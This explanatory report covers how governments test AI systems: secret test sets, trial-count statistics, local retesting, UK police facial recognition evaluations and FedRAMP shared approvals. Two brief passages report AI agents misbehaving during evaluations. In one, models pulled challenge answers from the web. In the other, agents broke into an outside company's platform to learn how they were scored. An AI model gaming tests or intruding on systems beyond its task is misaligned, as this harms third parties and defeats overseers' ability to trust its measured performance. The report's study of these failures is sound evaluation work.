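Under the manual, central offices set the procedure and the military services carry it out. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual, must approve any departure from it for systems on the director's oversight list. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental testing strategies for certain major programmes. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing methods and works with the other two offices on common tools.

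The services and other components designate the operational test agencies that plan and run the tests. These agencies also choose the independent test data and keep them from the developers. Only the test standard is central, and the tests themselves are local or delegated.

The programme manager in charge of acquiring the system must give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers can then check whether any training items appear in the test, which a civilian agency that buys a commercial model often can't do. But the programme manager also helps to set up the "trusted agent" who maintains the test data, so an official who may want the system to pass has some influence over who that agent is.

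The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Its biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department intended to add them when procedures for testing them had matured. Oddly, the manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

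The department does not appear to have revised the manual. Its published copy lists no changes, and the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, has entries up to April 2026 and still dates the parent instruction December 2024, its original date. The manual remains in use, since the Department of the Air Force's *MPM Version 15.6* added it to the service's acquisition guide. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of testing.

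The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI leaves out the frontier language models that the department wants to adopt within 30 days of release. Testers can still withhold an independent test set when they examine these models, but the manual does not require them to.

### Keeping the questions secret

A model trained on the test questions can score well by repeating memorized answers, so the questions have to stay secret. The rest of the test standard can be public, including what the test measures, how many questions it has and the passing score.

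Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every question passes through computers the vendor controls. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the questions, but the tester may have no way to check whether the vendor complies. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind tried in August, which uses cryptographically secure environments. A double-blind test lets the tester keep the questions secret without requiring the developer to hand over the model.

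Alternatively, the vendor can bring the model to the tester. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme, launched in July, in which NIST runs models on unreleased data in an isolated testbed. Some participants supply datasets, each with a task, and learn how the leading models perform on them. Others supply models and learn how their models compare with the rest on the same data. NIST will publish each model's scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

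The programme is still very small. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch the programme had results for only one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. A benefit agency could then contribute a set of past claims and see how every participating model scores them. However, participation is voluntary, so vendors that expect to do badly may stay away.

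Repeated attempts can also undermine a secret test. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a mediocre model, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The tester should limit attempts or use new questions each time, and should always report the number of attempts.

### Running the test

CAISI has drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a benchmark on a language model and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST's list of CAISI's publications showed no final version by late November.

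*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft calls for tests that treat models comparably, resemble real use and control costs. The draft also describes whether to allow internet access as a particularly important decision, because a model that can search the web may find the answers online.

In tests with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded someone's written account of the challenge and submitted the answer from it. NIST discovered this by analysing transcripts of what the agents did. Without the transcripts, the scores would have counted all four as successful hacks.

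Testers also have to decide what to keep the same for every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring rules, but allows the instructions to vary if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. That aim suits pre-release testing, but a tester working for the ten agencies should use the settings that the agencies will use. If a specialist spends a month improving the instructions for the fraud model, the score helps an agency only if the agency also receives those instructions.

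The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want common software for this work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes MYSTIC DEPOT, for which they invited proposals in March 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked for a set of benchmarks for government work and an evaluation harness, meaning software that runs the same tests on any model. Many programmes would share the harness, including on top secret networks and on computers with no outside connection.

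The harness has to simulate failing communications, carry out automated attacks on the model, and support comparisons of people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) adds that the harness must not favour particular vendors and that decision makers must be able to understand and act on the results. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks must distinguish levels of performance.

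These requirements are sensible, and the comparison of people with and without AI is the most valuable because it tests whether human review helps. But shared test software could be another source of shared failure. For example, a bug that counted refusals as correct answers would inflate the scores of every programme that used the software. A second team should repeat a sample of the tests with different software.

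A harness also needs suitable tests to run, and some ready-made ones are starting to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released DualChem in October to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Where none fits, an agency could build an assessment around its own objectives by following the draft four-stage method in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

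### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures does not show that a system never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%.

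Requiring zero failures is a harsh way to use this rule. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, one-tenth of a 1% limit, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers can reject fewer good models by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support "under 1%" | Trials needed to support "under 0.1%" | Chance of rejecting a model ten times better than the limit |
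|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 8% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 3% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | Under 0.1% |

The tester has to pick a row before starting. If the tester plans 300 trials, sees a failure and then decides to run another 175, a bad model gets two chances to pass.

The fraud model will wrongly flag some honest claimants however good it is, so its result depends on how far its error rate is below the 2% limit. If it flags 15 of 1,000 honest claims, the measured rate is 1.5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 2.3%, so the test has not shown that the true rate is under 2%. If it flags 60 of 4,000, the measured rate is still 1.5%, but the upper bound falls to about 1.9% and the model passes.

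Even 4,000 claims may be too few to protect a minority. If 400 of them come from people who filled in the form in their second language, and the model flags six, the upper bound for that group is almost 3%. A standard that sets a limit for each group must therefore specify how many claims the tester needs from each.

Errors in grading weaken the evidence too. Many testers now use one AI model to grade another's answers. If the grader misses one failure in five, 300 trials with no recorded failure provide only as much evidence as about 240 graded without error, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, which would show how often the grader misses failures.

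*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), addresses a related error. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 85 out of 100 right. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 85%, but its accuracy on all similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. An agency nearly always needs the second figure, because its staff will ask new questions.

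Testing alone will not be enough for the rarest failures. Supporting a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials with no failures. If a single failure could kill people, the case for the system has to rest partly on limits on what it can do, such as a mechanical lock that prevents a weapon from firing in certain directions.

### When ten agencies may pool their trials

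If ten agencies each run 300 trials and none of the 3,000 fails, they can claim that the average failure rate across the ten agencies is under 0.1%. This holds only if they all tested the same version with the same settings, counted failures in the same way and picked their cases at random from real work.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials split evenly across ten agencies, the testers can claim an average failure rate under 0.1%, but they can't claim that rate for each agency. Suppose the model never fails at nine agencies but fails in 1% of cases at the tenth. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, and there is about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the whole test, because only the 300 trials at the tenth agency could produce one. The people who depend on that agency would face ten times the claimed rate. The 300 trials there support only a claim that its failure rate is under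 1%.

Pooling is most useful for faults that do not depend on the agency. If all ten agencies use the same scanned form and the same software to read it, they can pool their trials to measure how often the software skips a page. They should not pool trials to measure something that depends on their claimants, records or staff, unless an average across the agencies is enough. An agency with unusual claimants should ask for enough trials of its own.

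Repeated trials cannot replace new cases. Running the same 300 claims ten times produces 3,000 results, but if the model scores each claim identically every time, those results provide no more evidence than the original 300.

### Writing down where the result applies

A score should come with a statement of its limits. For the fraud model, the report might state that version 3, at a threshold of 0.8, flagged 60 of the 4,000 honest claims filed online with the ten agencies in 2025. That is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.9%. The report should also state that the test did not cover paper claims, claims in other languages or the work of the investigators who read the flags. An agency can then see that it needs its own evidence for paper claims. A later version of the model would need new evidence too.

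The statement has to be narrow because AI can be sensitive to small differences. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, list this among the reasons why traditional comprehensive testing does not work for AI. A change in the input that people barely notice, or can't notice, may change the output. A tester who has checked a few sums on an ordinary calculator can be fairly confident about the sums in between, but it is much riskier to assume that a neural network will work on inputs between the tested ones.

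### Outdated tests and unpredictable agents

Tests also become less useful over time. Questions leak, fraudsters change their methods, and models improve until they all score close to the maximum, so the test no longer shows which is better. Under the Department of Defense manual, the independent test set is expected to grow over time, which helps with all three problems. But adding harder questions makes new scores incomparable with old ones, so the tester should keep some of the old questions or run the old model on the new questions.

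Agents are harder to test than models that give a single answer, because they choose their own tools and take many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time, if errors are independent and never corrected. Real agents correct some of their mistakes but can also build on a mistake for many steps, so a tester can't predict performance on a whole task from the score for a single step.

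Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy is not enough, even on whole tasks. The university's researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

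Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, yet one can be much easier to use safely. If an agent always fails at the same 30% of tasks, an agency can give those tasks to people. An agent that fails at random will complete a given task five times out of five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The Princeton researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but testers can find out only by repeating tasks.

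The researchers also want testers to report how bad the failures are, because a simple count would be the same for an agent that puts one date in the wrong format and an agent that deletes a database. A sensible standard would set separate limits for trivial and serious failures by the fraud model's successors, which may gather documents and contact claimants by themselves.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. According to the independent evaluator METR, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's platform in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored.

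Richard and colleagues give the most thorough assessment of how far tests of military AI agents can be trusted. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these depend on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. For instance, testers assume that they can set bounds on what a system might do, that it will behave in much the same way when they repeat a test, and that its objectives will stay fixed.

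They conclude that current methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave in the field. The requirements may be clear and the test data sound, but the data cannot show that the system will meet the requirements, because the test conditions no longer match those of use closely enough. A military programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to trust the system.

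Narrower claims are possible, although some depend on methods that are not yet mature. Testers could show that an agent works within a narrowly defined mission, that its steps were correct as well as its result, or that its behaviour varies only within a set limit from one run to the next. They could also show that software blocks certain actions while the agent is running. For an agent that helps benefit investigators, "it cannot stop a payment" is far easier to test than "it will treat claimants fairly", because testers can give the agent strong reasons to stop a payment and check whether the software blocks it.

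Richard and colleagues did not assess whether operators can supervise agents well enough, so their work gives no grounds for assuming human review will make up for what the tests miss. They expect some evidence to come only from use. They propose that, where testers cannot produce evidence at all, a named person or body be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and the existing evidence expire under conditions set in advance.

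## Testing again where the system will be used

A deploying unit can answer some of the questions that a central test leaves open, because it can test with its own cases, software and staff. Every figure in the central report on the fraud model may be right, and the report may still mislead an agency that assumes the figures apply to its own office.

### How a correct result misleads

Suppose the centre tests the fraud model at two thresholds. At the strict one, the model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, as in the earlier examples. At the loose one, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. These rates hold at every agency, but fraud is more common at some than at others. The table shows what happens to 10,000 claims.

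| Claims that are fraudulent | Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strict | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 10% | Loose | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | Strict | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 1% | Loose | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If, as before, catching a fraud is worth $1,000 and investigating an honest claimant costs $300, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one gains the high-fraud agency $19,000, because it catches 100 more frauds and investigates 270 more honest people. The same move costs the low-fraud agency $79,100, because it catches only ten more frauds and investigates 297 more honest people. If a centre set one threshold for both agencies, it would be a bad choice for one of them, however carefully the centre had measured the error rates.

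An agency that knows its own fraud rate can calculate this without another test. Changes in the error rates themselves are harder to predict. The model may flag seasonal workers, whose income varies, more often than it flagged the claimants in the central test. An agency that scans paper forms will feed the model some misread dates. The agency's software might also send a zero when a claimant leaves the income box blank, so that the model treats a missing answer as no income.

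The threshold also affects investigators' workload. At the loose threshold, the high-fraud agency has 1,350 flags to investigate, which would take more than 13 weeks at 20 a day, compared with about ten weeks at the strict threshold. If managers respond by halving the time for each file, investigators will probably catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Medical laboratories

American rules for medical laboratories have long combined central approval with local checks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves a blood test for sale, and the laboratory that buys it must then show that the test works in its own facility. This requirement is in the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations titled *Establishment and verification of performance specifications*.

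Before a laboratory reports any patient results from an unmodified test system, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy (how close results are to the true value), precision (how closely repeated results agree) and reportable range (the span of values over which results can be trusted). It must also verify that the manufacturer's reference intervals, the values expected in healthy people, suit its own patients.

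If the laboratory uses the test unchanged, it does not have to repeat the manufacturer's whole study. If it modifies the test or develops its own, it must establish the performance figures itself, find the smallest amount the test can detect, and check whether other substances interfere. In both cases the laboratory uses the figures to set its calibration and control procedures, and it must document all of this.

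The distinction between verifying and establishing would suit AI well. An agency that uses the fraud model exactly as the centre tested it should only have to verify the result. An agency that retrains the model, or rewrites a language model's instructions, has made something the centre never tested, so it should either establish the performance itself or ask the centre for a new test.

Verification happens once, so the federal rules add regular proficiency testing by an outside body. For most tests covered, an approved programme sends the laboratory at least five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least 80% right. For blood groups the pass mark is 100%. The staff who normally do the work must test the samples alongside patients' samples, using their usual methods. Laboratories may not compare answers before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere. Failing two rounds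 in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful participation and can lead to sanctions.

Testing five samples catches only gross failures. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong will still pass about 92% of rounds, while one that gets four in ten wrong will pass about 34%. A central tester could test software more strictly by sending all ten agencies the same 50 claims with known answers, to mix in with their ordinary work. Errors that every agency makes would suggest a problem with the model, while errors at only one would suggest a problem with that agency's software or staff.

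Testing a system again where it will be used would be harder for benefit agencies than it is for laboratories. A laboratory can buy a sample with a known amount of glucose, but benefit claims with known correct decisions are expensive to obtain.

### The Police National Database

British police forces share a facial recognition system that a central body tested in detail. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, called a probe image, perhaps from a doorbell camera. Software from the company Cognitec compares it with photographs taken in custody and lists the most similar ones. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces search about 19 million photographs about 25,000 times a month.

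The match threshold is the similarity score that a photograph must reach to appear on the list. Raising it removes wrong matches but also some correct ones.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that NPL photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and added about 180,000 real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right photograph came top in all but three of the searches for people in the collection, but every search for an absent person returns photographs of strangers.

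| Match threshold | Right person found, if present | Wrong match, if absent: everyone | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of wrong matches was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the software did much worse with Black women. Testing to a standard that required results by ethnicity and by sex, but not by both together, would not have shown this. At 0.9 there were no wrong matches, but a smaller difference between ethnic groups remained. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the collection, 91% of the white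 people and 87% of the Black people.

A wrong match can harm the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The effect on the public therefore depends on whom the police search for. NPL calculated that, at a threshold of 0.7, 34% of searches for people absent from the database would produce a wrong match if probe images were evenly divided among six groups by ethnicity and sex. If the images followed the national arrest figures, 13% would. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top wrong matches.

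A police force could repeat this calculation with its own mix of searches, without photographing anybody. A benefit agency can use the same method with its fraud rate.

Reweighting can't correct for other local differences. NPL's photographs were generally good, with the face in focus, and its collection was about a hundredth the size of the real one. A larger collection contains more strangers who might look like the person being searched for. If every photograph added the same independent chance of a wrong match, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. The real increase is probably smaller, since some faces attract many wrong matches and others almost none, but a force should still expect a rate above 0.2%.

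NPL also left out the people who check the matches. The Home Office relied heavily on these checks in its response, saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every match and look for other evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectors' November report, gives reasons to doubt that the checks always work. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

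By then, police forces had been able to search the database by face for more than a decade. A local test with real officers and doorbell footage could have revealed most of these problems before anyone became a suspect.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

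The Home Office and the council would not tell the reporters which threshold forces were using, but the Home Office's summary suggests it was about 0.8 or lower. The summary reports an over 99% chance of finding the right person at the police's operational setting, and NPL's results reached that rate only in this range. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a wrong match.

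The forces had a serious argument, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many offenders they would have missed, because it counts right and wrong matches together. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would leave about 10,500 more searches with no match. The police would lose little of value if most of the lost matches were strangers, but they would lose real suspects if many were the right person in a bad photograph.

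In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. The loss was probably larger with pictures from street cameras. The forces could have measured it by checking a few hundred searches that had lost their matches to see how many of those matches were correct. This modest local test would have given the council better evidence than complaints.

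A force's choice of threshold also affects people far outside its area, because the photographs come from all over the country. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, warned after the inspectors' report that innocent people could be arrested for crimes in towns they have never visited. Since a force does not answer to those people, a national body should set a minimum threshold that forces may raise.

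The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could not have helped to settle the dispute because it did not know about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

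Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5, released in 2020, when Cognitec had reached version 5.9. NPL was right to test the old version, because a good result for the new one would not have shown how well the police's version worked.

The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and NPL has tested that too. In December 2025 the Home Office said that forces could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned an operational test for early 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, says that forces can have the software from 2027 and describes it as "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier one, which depended on the setting. The government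 also plans to require independent bias tests for police technology and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

### What a local test found in Essex

Essex Police used a different kind of system, live facial recognition, in which cameras on vans compare passers-by with a watchlist. Before the force bought the system, the supplier gave it results from a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, according to a list of evidence published in February (Essex Police, 2026).

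NPL tested this software too. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds NPL focused on. A real difference can fail to reach significance if the sample is small, so this result does not prove that the system treats all groups alike.

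Researchers from the University of Cambridge then tested the system on nearly 200 recruits during one of the force's own deployments. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that it correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that it was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than members of other ethnic groups. The force paused its use of the cameras.

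The two tests conflict less than the headlines suggested. In a comparison from May 2026, Essex Police concluded that neither had found the software excessively prone to false identifications. Both had found that it was best at recognising Black men. The unfairness in Essex was therefore that a white man on the watchlist was more likely than a Black man on it to walk past unnoticed. In the national database, by contrast, the main problem was wrong matches. The Essex system would have passed a test standard that limited only false identifications.

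By 20 March the force was preparing to resume with updated software and revised policies, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026), a summary of the broadcaster's report. The force believed the update had corrected the problem. It may have, but the updated software is a new version, so somebody should repeat both tests on it.

### A minimum local test

A local test can be much smaller than the central one because it only has to check what might differ locally. For an agency about to adopt the fraud model, the test could have six steps.

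1. The agency checks that it is getting the version and settings that the central report covers, for the same purpose. If not, it needs a new central test or a full test of its own.
2. It compares its claims with those in the central test, including how people file them and in which languages. From the central error rates and its own fraud rate, it calculates how many flags to expect, how many will be right and how long investigators will need.
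3. It sends 100 claims that the centre has already scored through its own software. The scores should match the centre's. If they differ, the fault probably lies in the connection between the agency's software and the model.
4. It runs the model on a random sample of its recent claims, without letting the scores affect anybody, and investigates the claims that the model flags.
5. Its ordinary caseworkers handle flags at their normal workload, with some deliberately wrong flags mixed in to see whether they catch them.
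6. It writes down the results, the chosen threshold and anything it could not test. It gives this record to the official who will approve the system, and reports any faults to the centre.

The fourth step takes less work than it seems to. At the loose threshold, the model should flag about 60 of every 1,000 claims at the low-fraud agency, and roughly 50 of those should be honest. If investigators find 100 honest claims among those flagged, the model is doing much worse than it did in the centre's tests. Checking flagged claims does not show how many frauds the model misses. Even investigating all 1,000 claims would turn up only about ten frauds, and if the model had caught eight of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The agency is better off relying on the centre's figure for that rate.

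| Central result | Can the agency accept it without repeating the test? |
|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught | Usually, if the version, threshold and type of claim are the same |
| Share of honest claims wrongly flagged | Only after checking it on a local sample |
| Error rates for each group of claimants | Usually, if the central sample of each group was large enough; the agency applies them to its own mix |
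| Share of flags that are right | No; the agency recalculates it from its own fraud rate |
| Resistance to deliberate attack | Yes for the model itself, but not for the agency's connections to it |
| Quality of human review | No |
| Any result for another version | No |

Police forces have already divided the work in this way. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from tests by America's NIST that their software used a strong algorithm. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they accepted those results and asked NPL to test how the software performed in policing conditions. NPL later reused the photographs from that work to test the Cognitec software. This makes the results comparable, but both tests miss anything that the 401 volunteers don't represent. Forces that run their own tests should therefore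 recruit different volunteers.

Agencies will object that they lack the time or staff. Those with similar claimants could reduce the work by sharing the sample of claims, but each would still have to test its own software connection and caseworkers. Like the central tester, each agency should set its pass marks before it begins testing.

Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, proposes one more step when the system goes live. In his example, a department uses AI to send letters to the right caseworkers. During the first weeks, it records what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately the AI routes them and whether it treats different groups equally. It then sets limits and alerts staff when they are exceeded. The proposal is sensible, although he has not yet evaluated it in practice. But the department may treat a fault present from the first day as normal. If the fraud model wrongly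 flags 10% of honest claims in its first month, an alert set at 12% will not catch the fault. The agency should compare the first weeks with the central result and the local test before it accepts them as a baseline.

### Estimating what both tests missed

Two separate tests also make it possible to estimate how many faults nobody has found. Suppose the centre finds 40 faults in the fraud model and an agency finds 25, of which 20 are the same. The agency found half of the centre's faults (20 of 40). If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 25 faults are half of the total, so there are 50:

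estimated total = (40 × 25) / 20 = 50

The two tests found 45 different faults between them (40 + 25 − 20), so about five of the estimated 50 remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They might catch, mark and release 40 fish, then catch 25 a few days later and count how many have marks.

The estimate is rough because, with numbers this small, chance alone could put the number of unfound faults anywhere between none and about 11. It also depends on correctly matching the faults that both teams found. If the teams describe five of the shared faults so differently that nobody recognises them as matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimated total rises to about 67, with 17 apparently unfound.

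A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a fault found in one test is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low. If both also test only online claims, and the model has another 30 faults that affect only paper claims, the estimate will still be 50 when the true total is about 80. An estimate of five unfound faults is therefore better read as "at least five or so". The estimate can also be too high if the centre concentrates on the model's scoring and the agency on unusual claimants, because they will then find few of the same faults.

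The estimate should exclude faults in the agency's own software, because the centre had no chance of finding them. Suppose the five faults that only the agency found all came from its form scanner. The agency then found 20 faults in the model, all of them among the 40 the centre had already found, so the estimated total is 40 (40 × 20 / 20), with none left to find. The two teams therefore have to sort the faults by where they arise before calculating the estimate.

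The agency's testers should also finish their own search before they see the centre's list. If they read it first, they will find the same faults more easily, the overlap will grow, and the estimate will fall even though the model has not improved. Afterwards they should check whether each fault on the centre's list also occurs with their own claims.

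## Sharing approvals and delegating tests

After an agency finishes its local test, it has to decide whether to approve the fraud model. If ten agencies each prepare this decision from scratch, they will duplicate work, but a central authority that examines every product itself will keep vendors waiting. Governments can spread the work in two ways. Agencies can share an approval, as they do in the United States for cloud services, so that later agencies rely on the evidence behind the first one's decision. Or the authority can delegate the tests to a laboratory or even to the manufacturer, as the United States does for aircraft and voting machines.

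### "Do once, use many times"

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, meaning software and storage that agencies use on a company's computers. It began in 2011 and is part of the General Services Administration. Before then, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, agencies vetted services separately and sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times". Typically, a company hires an outside assessor to check its encryption, access controls and other protections. An agency and FedRAMP review the results, and other agencies can then use the whole file.

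Sharing reviews could save agencies many hours. If a full review takes 500 hours and reading another agency's review takes 40, ten agencies would spend 5,000 hours on separate reviews, but only 860 if one did the review and the other nine read it. By the end of fiscal 2021, agencies had reused the authorizations of 239 providers more than 2,700 times, an average of about 11 times per provider, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' 2022 bill, the *FedRAMP Authorization Act*.

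Congress put the principle into law that December, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. Agencies must presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP file is adequate for their own decisions. An agency that finds the file "wholly or substantially deficient" must record its reasons in the file, where other agencies can see them. An agency head may also set extra security requirements if there is a "demonstrable need". The law expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

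The presumption applies only to the evidence, and the agency still makes the decision. The rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June require every agency to complete its own "authorization to operate" for any system that uses a certified service, review the provider's security guide, and choose the relevant settings. The agency may not demand more material from the provider unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and tells FedRAMP.

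FedRAMP used to call its own decision an "authorization" too, which made it easy to mistake for the agency's. It switched to "certification" in May 2026 to avoid the confusion, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new word could still mislead a buyer of AI. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Flock Safety, the licence plate reader company, has a pilot certification. That certification concerns the security of Flock's cloud service, so a police force can't learn from it how often the cameras misread a plate.

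### Why the reviews were slow and agencies repeated them

FedRAMP (2025) says it was "operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal 2025. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP had authorized only a little over 350 in 13 years. A new service also needed an agency to sponsor it, and few agencies wanted to. An industry group complained that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used and relied on other departments' work. Oates's theory of spillovers predicts this reluctance, because the sponsor pays for a review that mostly benefits others.

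GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that the 24 largest agencies increased their use of FedRAMP authorizations by about 60% between 2019 and 2023, but nine of them also used services that lacked one. Estimates of authorization costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies had no guidance on which costs to count.

A company that has finished the process may still have to repeat parts of it for each customer. Representative James Walkinshaw makes this complaint in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, an interview sponsored by the technology reseller Carahsoft. He adds that some agencies lack the staff to read a finished file and issue their own approval.

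Repeated questions are sometimes justified. An official who approves a service takes the blame for a breach and gets little credit for saving a vendor's time, so it is natural to ask for more evidence. Requiring agencies to report extra requests to FedRAMP is a good compromise. It discourages unnecessary requests, and if six agencies ask for the same missing document, FedRAMP can see that the standard file should include it.

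### How a shared approval became hard to refuse

ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's GCC High shows how sharing approvals can go wrong. GCC High is a version of the company's email and office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, after reviews by an outside assessor and the department's own staff. The file then went to FedRAMP, whose reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the software encrypted data on its way between servers.

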